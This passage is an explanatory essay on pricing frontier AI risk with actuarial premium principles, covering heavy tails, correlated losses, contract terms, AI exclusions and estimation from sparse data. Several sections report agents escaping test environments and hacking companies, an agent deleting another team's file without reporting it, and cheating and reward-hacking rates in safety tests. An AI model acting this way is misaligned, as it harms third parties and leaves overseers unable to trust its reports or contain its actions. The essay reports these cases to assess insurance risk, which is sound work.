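# Pricing Frontier AI Risk with Actuarial Premium Principles

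## What an insurance premium pays for and why frontier AI strains it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The handful of companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called developers. The far more numerous businesses that use them in their own products and operations are called deployers. Both can harm other people and suffer losses themselves, so both have reason to want insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the market and found that insurers now sell some cover written for AI while excluding AI from a number of older policies.

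An insurer has to set its price before anyone knows what the losses will be. Actuaries calculate this price, the premium, from a distribution of possible losses, using general rules called premium principles. How well these rules work for catastrophic AI losses depends on what a premium has to cover and on how much ordinary insurance relies on selling many similar policies.

### The parts of a premium

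The core of any premium is the expected loss. This is the average annual loss under the policy, with each possible payment weighted by its probability. A policy with a 5% chance of paying $10,000 has an expected loss of $500. Whatever the insurer charges above that is the loading, and it has three components:

Premium = expected loss + risk loading + cost of capital + expenses

OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, lists sales commissions, premium taxes, salaries and buildings among an insurer's expenses. The risk loading compensates the insurer for the chance that claims exceed the average, and for the chance that it misestimated the average. The cost of capital is the return investors require for providing the money an insurer needs, beyond its premiums, to pay claims in a bad year.

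Risk loading and cost of capital overlap, and many pricing methods use only one of them. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Pricing and allocation* gives the premium before expenses as P = L + ιQ, where L is the expected loss, Q is the investors' capital and ι is the return they require. In its worked example, an insurer expects losses of 46.6 and needs assets of 100 to cover the worst case, and its investors require a 15% return. The premium is 53.6, and investors supply the other 46.4. The premium exceeds the expected loss by 7.0, which is the investors' 15% return. Adding a full risk loading to this premium would charge the customer twice for the same risk.

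Tsanakas and Desli (2005), in *Measurement and Pricing of Risk in Insurance Markets*, note that actuaries traditionally treated the expected loss as the fair premium, but that this ignores both the variability of losses and people's dislike of risk. Charging exactly the expected loss would also leave a large car insurer short in roughly half of all years, even before it paid its staff.

### Pooling many small losses

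The loading for risk can be small in car insurance. According to preliminary figures in Verisk's *2024 Executive Insights* (2024), US insurers received about 4.5 collision claims a year for every 100 cars between spring 2023 and spring 2024, and the average claim was $7,155. The expected loss is therefore 0.045 × $7,155, or about $322 per car a year.

That average is a poor forecast for a single car, because the usual loss is zero and the occasional one is thousands of dollars. If every claim were the average size, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) would be about $1,483, or 4.6 times the expected loss. But the standard deviation of the average claim per car shrinks with the square root of the number of cars, provided the crashes are independent.

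| Cars insured | Expected claims in a year | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $32,000 | $14,800 | 46% |
| 10,000 | $3.2 million | $148,000 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | $322 million | $1.5 million | 0.46% |

If the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations and pays investors 15% on it, the capital costs about $67 per car each year with 100 cars and 67 cents with a million. Real claims vary in size, which raises all these figures somewhat but doesn't change the pattern.

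Real insurers hold much more capital than this, partly because some changes, such as a rise in repair costs, affect every car at once. The cost of holding that capital is still modest. OpenActTexts calculates a profit provision of 8.6% of the premium for an insurer with one dollar of capital for every two dollars of premium, a required after-tax return of 12% and a tax rate of 30%. In Verisk's figures, claims were 74% of collision premiums, which implies a premium of about $435 for the $322 of expected loss.

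The multiple is the premium divided by the expected loss, here about 1.35. It is the reciprocal of the loss ratio. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society monograph, catastrophe insurers sometimes prefer the multiple because their loss ratios look "embarrassingly low".

### What changes with frontier AI

The car calculation works because no single crash matters much to the insurer, crashes are mostly independent of each other, and the 4.5% is based on millions of past claims. All three conditions are harder to meet for catastrophic AI risk.

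Heavy tails are the first difficulty in pricing frontier AI risk. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when a few enormous losses can account for most of the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy with Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. An error like the chatbot's costs an airline a discount, while misuse of a model like Mythos could damage critical infrastructure.

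Losses are correlated when one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders at the same time. Leung and colleagues checked several AI perils against six conditions for insurability. Hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, met all six. The failure of a model shared by many businesses violated three: independent losses, a bounded maximum loss, and a premium buyers are willing to pay.

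Poor observation means insurers have few relevant claims to learn from, and the technology changes before more can accumulate. According to the figures Trout and colleagues use, the length of task that AI agents can finish without human help doubles about every four months. At that pace, claims from two years ago involve agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and has a commercial interest in promoting new underwriting methods, but the problem with old data follows from the doubling time alone.

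### Example A: all or nothing

Two invented policies make it possible to compare pricing rules on the same risk. Their probabilities are illustrative, not estimates of what any real AI system will do.

Example A pays $1 billion if a specified AI catastrophe happens during the year, and otherwise pays nothing. It comes in three versions.

| Annual probability | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ expected loss |
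|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $99.5 million | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $31.6 million | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 million | 100 |

A premium of $30 million for the 1% version would be three times the expected loss. An insurer would need about 47,000 such policies, with independent losses, to get results as steady as those from a pool of 10,000 cars. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, and rarer catastrophes require even more policies.

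Much of the mathematics of pricing runs through the survival function, which gives the probability that a loss exceeds x:

S(x) = Pr(X > x)

In the 1% version of Example A, S(x) stays at 0.01 for every amount below $1 billion and then drops to zero. The expected loss equals the area under this curve, which is a rectangle 0.01 high and $1 billion wide, so it is again $10 million. Wang (1996) used this relationship between expected loss and area as the starting point for a family of pricing rules in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*.

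### Example B: a loss of unknown size

Example B has a 2% chance each year of producing a loss. When a loss occurs it is at least $100 million, and its size follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few very large values. For amounts of $100 million or more:

S(x) = 0.02 × ($100 million ÷ x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. Example B uses values of 1.5 and 0.8. At 1.5, a loss ten times larger is about 32 times less likely to be exceeded. At 0.8, it is only about 6 times less likely. Size then grows faster than probability falls, so each tenfold band of larger losses adds more to the average than the band below it. The average loss is infinite whenever the tail index is 1 or less.

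Actual policies have a limit, the most the insurer will pay. A layer is the slice of loss between two amounts. Insurers often sell a large cover in layers, with different companies taking different slices. The expected loss of a layer that starts at a and has width h is the area under the survival function across that slice:

Expected loss of the layer = ∫ S(x) dx, from a to a + h

The first $100 million of Example B has an expected loss of $2 million whichever tail index applies. The layer from $100 million to $1 billion has an expected loss of $2.7 million at a tail index of 1.5 and $5.8 million at 0.8. The gap widens quickly in higher layers.

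| Example B | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a loss above $1 billion | 0.063% | 0.32% |
| Annual chance of a loss above $10 billion | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| Expected loss with a $1 billion limit | $4.7 million | $7.8 million |
| Expected loss with a $10 billion limit | $5.6 million | $17.1 million |
| Expected loss with a $100 billion limit | $5.9 million | $31.8 million |
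| Expected loss with no limit | $6 million | Infinite |

Raising the limit from $1 billion to $100 billion adds about a quarter to the expected loss if the tail index is 1.5, but multiplies it by four if the index is 0.8. An underwriter who can't tell which index applies can estimate the expected loss on a $1 billion policy to within a factor of two, but has very little basis for pricing a $100 billion one.

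For independent losses on policies with no limit, the tail index also determines how well pooling works. Car insurance follows the square-root rule, so cutting the relative fluctuation to a tenth takes 100 times as many policies. With a tail index of 1.5, the variance is infinite and the same improvement takes about 1,000 times as many. With a tail index of 0.8, adding policies to a large portfolio raises the typical average loss per policy, and 10,000 times as many policies make it about ten times higher.

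### From a distribution to a price

A premium principle is a rule H that takes the distribution of a loss X and gives a price:

P = H(X)

One simple principle is to charge the expected loss plus 30%. Gerber (1974), in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, defined a principle as a general rule of this kind, leaving expenses aside. He allowed premiums to be infinite and called a risk with an infinite premium uninsurable. Example B with a tail index of 0.8 and no limit is uninsurable in this sense under any principle that charges at least the expected loss, because its expected loss is infinite. With a $1 billion limit, the same risk has an expected loss of $7.8 million, so its premium can be finite.

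The premium calculated with a premium principle need not be the price on the contract. Tsanakas and Desli describe it as an actuarial benchmark that the underwriter consults before setting a price that also reflects supply and demand. They add that the benchmark and the price should agree in aggregate, across portfolios and years. Car insurers have years of claims to use in that comparison, but an underwriter providing catastrophe cover to a frontier developer would have hardly any claims experience to compare with the benchmark.

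### The promised payment and the harm done

Insurers price the payment that the contract promises, which can be far smaller than the harm. If the catastrophe in Example A caused $50 billion of damage, the policy would still pay $1 billion, and the premium would reflect only that 2% of the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no single company holds more than $20 billion of property and liability cover. Trout also expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the COVID-19 pandemic at roughly $20 trillion, a thousand times the most cover that any one company holds.

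A low premium is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. In Example B with a tail index of 0.8, the expected harm is infinite, while a policy with a $1 billion limit has an expected loss of less than $8 million a year. A regulator could badly misjudge the danger from the price of that policy, even if the insurer priced it correctly.

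## Setting the contract: whose loss, which harms and up to what limit

A premium principle calculates a price from the distribution of the insurer's payments. The contract determines those payments, so the underwriter and the buyer must first agree on whose losses the policy covers, what triggers a payment, and how much the insurer will pay.

### Whose loss

The same model failure produces different losses for a developer and a deployer. One defect could bring claims against the developer from all over the world, while each deployer would face only its own losses and its own customers' claims.

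A policy can cover the buyer's own losses, its liability to others, or both. If a logistics company's AI system fails for three days, the company loses revenue, and its customers may also claim compensation for late deliveries. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that existing cyber or property insurance might cover the lost revenue. The customers' claims fall under liability insurance. The developer of the AI model could face similar claims from every other company that relied on the model.

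To price liability cover, an underwriter has to estimate both how likely a catastrophe is and how likely courts are to hold the developer responsible. Suppose the 1% version of Example A covers only a developer's liability, and courts would hold the developer responsible for 40% of such catastrophes (an invented figure). The expected loss then falls from $10 million to $4 million.

### The trigger

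The trigger is the event that obliges the insurer to pay. Example A has a parametric trigger, so the insurer pays a fixed sum when a specified event occurs, whatever the damage. Example B works like ordinary insurance and covers the actual loss, up to the policy's limit if it has one. A parametric policy avoids arguments about the size of the loss, but the payment may be far from the actual damage, and both sides need an event that an outsider can verify.

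Existing AI insurance policies mostly define coverage by a kind of failure. According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, the policy from the AI insurance firm Armilla covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI product fails to perform as intended, for example by making critical errors or hallucinating. This definition suits a chatbot that misquotes a price, but it fits misuse less well because a model that helps a criminal write malware may be working exactly as built.

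A policy can cover either harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim arrives a decade later (an "occurrence" policy), or claims that arrive during the year (a "claims-made" policy). A claims-made policy lets the insurer change its price or withdraw as it learns more about a model, but the buyer may then have no cover when an old problem comes to light.

### The limit and the deductible

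The deductible is the part of each loss that the buyer bears. For a loss X, a deductible d and a maximum payment m, the insurer pays:

Payment = min(max(X − d, 0), m)

The contract covers a layer of losses of width m that starts at d. The expected payment is at most m times the probability of a claim, so it is finite for any finite limit m, even when the tail index is below 1.

A deductible makes cover cheaper but harder to price. The table shows Example B with three different deductibles. In each case, cover ends at $1 billion of loss.

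| Deductible | Annual chance of a claim, tail index 1.5 | Annual chance of a claim, tail index 0.8 | Expected payment, tail index 1.5 | Expected payment, tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | $4.7 million | $7.8 million |
| $100 million | 2% | 2% | $2.7 million | $5.8 million |
| $500 million | 0.18% | 0.55% | $0.5 million | $2.1 million |

The heavier tail raises the expected payment by about two thirds with no deductible, and almost quadruples it with a $500 million deductible. A rich developer might be willing to bear the first $500 million itself, but the insurer would then cover only the part of the distribution it knows least about.

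A low limit has the opposite effect. Every loss in Example B is at least $100 million, so a policy with a $25 million limit and no deductible pays its full limit on every loss. Its expected loss is $500,000 whichever tail index applies, so the insurer needs to know how often losses happen but not how large they are.

### Grouping claims from one cause

Policies usually apply the deductible and limit to each "occurrence", and may also set an aggregate limit, which caps the total paid for the year. When one faulty model harms hundreds of people, the definition of an occurrence can affect the payout more than the size of the limit.

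Suppose a policy has a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit per occurrence, and a single model error harms 200 customers.

| Loss per customer | Insurer pays if this is one occurrence | Insurer pays if these are 200 occurrences | 200 occurrences with a $25 million aggregate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3 million | $10 million | $400 million | $25 million |

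Which definition favors the insurer depends on the size of the individual losses. Counting each loss as a separate occurrence protects the insurer when there are many small losses, because the deductible applies to each one, but exposes it to a huge payout when the losses are large. The aggregate limit caps the payout to one policyholder, but not the insurer's total payout when the same error also affects its other customers.

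### Excluding the model provider

An insurer can deal with shared errors by excluding losses that originate with an upstream model provider. In another example with invented figures, 1,000 deployers use the same model and each has $10 million of cover. Each year, every deployer has a 2% chance of a full-limit claim from its own mistake, independent of the others, and there is a 1% chance that the model fails and all of them claim in full.

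| | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Claims if the shared model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider failures covered | About $300 million | About $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Provider failures excluded | $200 million | $44 million | None from the failure |

The exclusion removes a third of the expected claims and more than 95% of the standard deviation. The correlation between any two policies drops from about 0.33 to zero. In practice some correlation would remain, because an attack technique may work on several providers' models and one court ruling can affect many deployers.

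The exclusion is close to ideal for the insurer, but it leaves deployers without protection against a failure they have little power to prevent. Although a deployer can test its own product and supervise its own staff, it can't inspect the weights or training of a model it rents, and most deployments rely on three providers.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Many businesses have some unintended AI insurance because their older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. This is called "silent" cover. For example, the law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy can pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers faulty professional work, can pay for a software failure.

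Insurers set the premiums for these policies largely from past claims. Small AI losses will gradually add to those claims and raise premiums, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no effect on them. An insurer with 10,000 liability policies, each with a $1 million limit, would owe $500 million if one model failure produced full claims on 5% of them, and it might have collected no premium for that possibility.

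In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk unit that writes standard policy wording, released optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from commercial general liability policies. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for E&O, fiduciary, and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies, which applies to any use or development of AI and to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

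The wording matters because AI is becoming part of ordinary work. ISO defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content such as text, images or code. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, quotes a presenter who warned that such language could produce "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". If AI contributes to 10% of a company's claims today and 40% in three years, the same wording will remove four times as much cover.

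Brokers have objected to broad AI exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, expects them to cause "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI is a development of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh is paid to arrange cover, so it has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow, but Studer's point still holds. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A business might then lose its whole liability policy rather than only its cover for AI.

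It is hard to tell how far the exclusions have spread. In Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, an AI insurance startup that sells cover to fill the gap, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. That prediction was too high. In September 2026, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a divided market with no clear standard. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most clients did not know what their own policies covered.

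Insurers are making these changes with few paid claims to guide them. Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025. But the categories it lists are patents, copyright and privacy, which are poor guides to the cost of an attack on a power grid.

### The AI policies on sale

Companies can buy explicit AI cover in modest amounts. Armilla (2026) announced in January that it had raised its limit to $25 million per organization, with backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. That is 2.5% of the payment in Example A. With a limit this low, the insurer largely avoids having to estimate the tail of the loss distribution.

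Armilla also sells a combined arrangement, Vanguard AI, with the insurer Chaucer. Chaucer's policy covers breaches, ransomware, outages and failures of technology services, with a $10 million cyber limit. Armilla's policy covers losses from a model's behavior when no cyber event has occurred, with an aggregate limit of $25 million or more. The limits are separate, so an AI claim doesn't use up a company's cyber cover.

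The boundary between the two policies will be hard to enforce. Saini notes that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other companies without being told to. The victim would see such an incident as a cyberattack, while the developer would see it as a model failure. Vanguard AI has pre-agreed rules for allocating losses between the two policies, so the parties at least argue about the allocation before a loss occurs.

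Sellers also differ in what they want to know about the buyer. AIUC, a startup that Fortune (2025) profiled, combines insurance with a technical standard and independent audits, in which testers try to make agents leak data or act dangerously. Customers with safer systems pay lower premiums. Testudo promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits", but refuses to insure developers, or vendors that modify foundation models for a particular use. It makes up for knowing less about its customers by excluding the riskiest companies, which must look for cover elsewhere.

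Developers have had to arrange their own cover. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI has considered "self insurance", setting aside investors' money to pay claims. This would not transfer any of the risk to anyone else.

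### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic discussed the shortage of cover in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that the company told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic doubts whether one insurer, or the whole industry, would have the capacity or expertise to cover such losses.

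More capital would let insurers offer higher limits, but they would still need the expertise to set a price. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a filing like Anthropic's S-1, so we can't infer from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

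Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, points to two further disclosures. The first is that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other parties with no maximum. A developer that gives one to a customer is in effect selling that customer unlimited insurance. The indemnity also undoes some of the spreading of risk among deployers, because the developer takes back losses that would have fallen on many companies. For a risk like Example B with a tail index of 0.8, the expected cost of an uncapped indemnity is infinite in theory, and only the limit on what the developer can pay makes it finite.

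The second disclosure is that insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Semafor had reported earlier that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Abrams (2025) notes that D&O policies often exclude intellectual property disputes. So an insured company can face a large uncovered loss without a catastrophe or a new kind of harm. The settlement was 60 times the $25 million limit that Armilla offers.

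### Judgment-proofness

Even if insurers offered unlimited cover, a developer might not want it. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that its liabilities exceed what it can pay. If it has assets A and owes damages X, it loses only the smaller amount:

Developer's loss = min(X, A)

Victims bear the losses that a developer cannot pay. For example, a developer with $500 million that faces Example B with a tail index of 0.8 has an expected loss of its own of $5.8 million a year without insurance. A policy with a $10 billion limit would have an expected loss of $17.1 million a year, so even with no loading, the premium would be almost three times the average loss the developer could avoid.

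Cover above the value of a developer's assets could prevent a large claim from bankrupting it, if the policy is big enough. But much of the extra payout would go to victims whom a bankrupt developer would never have compensated, and the developer has little reason to pay for that unless a law or a customer requires it.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic faced possible damages of up to $1 trillion in the copyright case, when investors valued the company at $183 billion. Had it lost and owed the full amount, its shareholders could have lost their entire investment, with more than $800 billion still unpaid.

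Anthropic is much richer now. Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion, more than six times the $20 billion that Trout estimated as the most liability and property cover any single company holds. Cash is only a rough guide to what victims could collect, because Anthropic also has other assets and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Still, it has $50 billion to lose, so it lacks insurance for a loss of that size mainly because insurers don't offer enough cover, not because it is judgment-proof.

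The incentive problem returns for a trillion-dollar loss, and it affects safety as well as insurance. Suppose a precaution would cut the annual chance of such a loss from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but a developer with $131 billion would save only about $66 million. If the precaution cost $100 million a year, a developer that considered only its own finances would decline it.

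## Estimating the chance and size of loss from very little data

Once the contract defines the payment, the insurer has to estimate how often it will pay and how much. An insurer of frontier developers has almost no past claims to work from, so it needs other evidence.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose five developers each operate for four years without a catastrophe. Together they have 20 clean developer-years. If the annual probability of a catastrophe is p and the developer-years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that gives a record this clean only a 5% chance:

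(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

For longer records the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of years.

| Clean developer-years | 95% upper bound on annual probability | Expected loss on a $1 billion policy at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | $139 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | $30 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | $10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $100,000 |

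Ten developers would need 300 years to accumulate 3,000 developer-years.

The short record also barely helps distinguish the three versions of Example A. A record of 20 developer-years without a loss has an 82% chance of occurring if the annual probability is 1%, and a 99.8% chance if it is 0.01%. The expected losses in those two cases differ by a factor of 100, but the record is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower probability.

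Even this bound assumes that the developers fail independently, but they use similar training methods and face many of the same attackers. If any catastrophe would strike all five in the same year, the record amounts to four observations, and the upper bound rises to 53%.

### Substitutes for claims data

Trout and colleagues propose using safety tests as "quasi-actuarial data" until real claims accumulate. Their pricing formula is:

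Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give a basic expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident. Underwriters can often estimate it from similar losses that didn't involve AI, because a data breach caused by a chatbot resembles one caused by an employee. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how badly it can fail, helps estimate the most severe losses. Probability is the failure rate per unit of use, estimated from simulated runs under normal conditions. Exposure is the amount of use, which the insurer would ideally measure directly rather than infer from the customer's revenue. The other terms adjust for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry, and accumulation risk, which is the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once.

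A hypothetical deployer's agent handles 500,000 tasks a year. It fails seriously once in a million tasks, at an average cost of $200,000, so the basic expected loss is $100,000 a year. Multiplying this by 0.8 for good safeguards and by 1.5 for work in finance gives $120,000. With an accumulation factor of 1.25 and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $167,000, or 1.39 times the adjusted expected loss.

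The failure rate is the hardest of these inputs to support with data. After 10,000 test runs without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.03%, or 150 failures a year for this deployer, compared with the half a failure a year assumed in the example. Supporting that assumption, which is a rate of one in a million runs, would take about three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible for a simple chatbot, but nobody can run three million realistic tests of an attack on a national power grid.

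Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if severity and probability are both three times too low, the premium is nine times too low. Trout and colleagues intend the formula mainly for deployers. They expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion.

Incident reports describe real failures but usually omit the number of tasks that went well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified user reports, 3.4% of them rated severe. An underwriter can use these collections to see what kinds of failure to insure against, but can't estimate a claim rate from them, because people post about failures far more often than about uneventful tasks.

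Trout and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI use leads to incidents by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest losses also seem to be growing. For example, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

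Insurers can use scenarios to estimate losses that have no precedent. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber insurers relied on scenarios and catastrophe models before they had long claims histories. An underwriter might put the chance that criminals get a model to help attack a power grid at 20% a year, the chance that the attack works at 10%, and the chance that damage then reaches $1 billion at 5%. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.1% a year, the middle version of Example A. If each figure could be half or double the true value, the true annual chance could be from 0.0125% to 0.8%. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

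### Pricing from an agent's logs

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to connect what an agent does with what it costs. They price each task separately, using the customer, the type of task and the trace (the log of the agent's messages and calls to other software). The same command to delete a file might be harmless in a test folder but ruinous in a bank's records.

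Their method has three steps. A program first sorts the actions in the log into classes, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action for irreversibility, the amount it could affect, uncertainty, its position in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that changes nothing has a risk of zero. Finally, fixed rules combine the risk score with the customer's assets and the contract terms:

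Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

p is the probability of a claim, v is a discount for doubtful attribution, ρ is the share of the loss the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit. The premium is the expected claim, plus a percentage of it, plus a charge based on expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

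Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks with four types of customer. A flat price differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the traces. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would leave and the flat price would have to rise.

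The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks because the same rules define the expected claims and supply the information used to set the prices. Experts reviewed 300 of the method's economic labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which they calibrated from public incidents rather than paid claims. On 5,000 real coding logs, the risk score was only moderately good at identifying failures. Given one failed and one successful run, it would rank the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

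The logs seem more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding tasks, Xu and colleagues used the trace to decide when to step in before an agent acted. This cut expected shortfall by 72% and required reviewing 18.8% of the tasks. A panel of AI reviewers reviewed 51.3% to achieve the same reduction.

The method has the least support for large losses. When Xu and colleagues priced one type of customer using data from the other three, the error fell by 99.6% for customers whose agents only read data, but by 68.9% for financial customers. The financial customers had the heaviest tail and only 41 sampled tasks. The theorem also requires many comparable tasks within a defined role, and it excludes agents that improve themselves or set new goals. The method can therefore be used to price a deployer's bookkeeping agent, but it doesn't cover a developer's most dangerous research.

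### Whether cheating scores predict claims

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan released test results that an underwriter might consider using. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

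Some of this cheating could lead to a claim. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the idea that small-scale cheating is a warning of worse behavior. This idea also has some support outside the tests. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

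An underwriter who priced in proportion to these scores would charge users of the worst model almost 80 times as much as users of the best. Established insurers vary premiums much less in response to safety information. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers adjust them by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Much cheating just produces poor work, which costs an insurer nothing if the policy doesn't cover it. Businesses may also supervise an unreliable model more closely or give it less important tasks.

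Tests of single agents may also miss how agents behave in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A deployer that runs hundreds of agents together could therefore have far more failures than single-agent tests suggest, and the failures would occur in clusters.

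Small differences between models' test scores may be due to chance. In cheating tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With 475 runs per model, chance could easily produce that gap. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so it can distort the other test scores that an underwriter relies on.

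An insurer can learn how much more to charge for a bad score only from claims. Suppose it has 1,000 customers using one model and 1,000 using another, and the second model doubles the annual claim rate from 1% to 2%. The insurer would expect 10 claims a year from the first group and 20 from the second, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the claim rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need ten times as many customers to get equally strong evidence.

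### Why last year's frequency misleads

Even a good estimate of last year's risk may be a poor guide to next year's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

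Suppose the chance of a loss in Example B was 2% last year and is multiplied by 1.5 each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in a year (an invented relationship).

| Assumption about progress | Chance of a loss next year | Expected loss, $1 billion limit, tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, so last year's frequency applies | 2% | $4.7 million |
| Old pace | 3% | $7.1 million |
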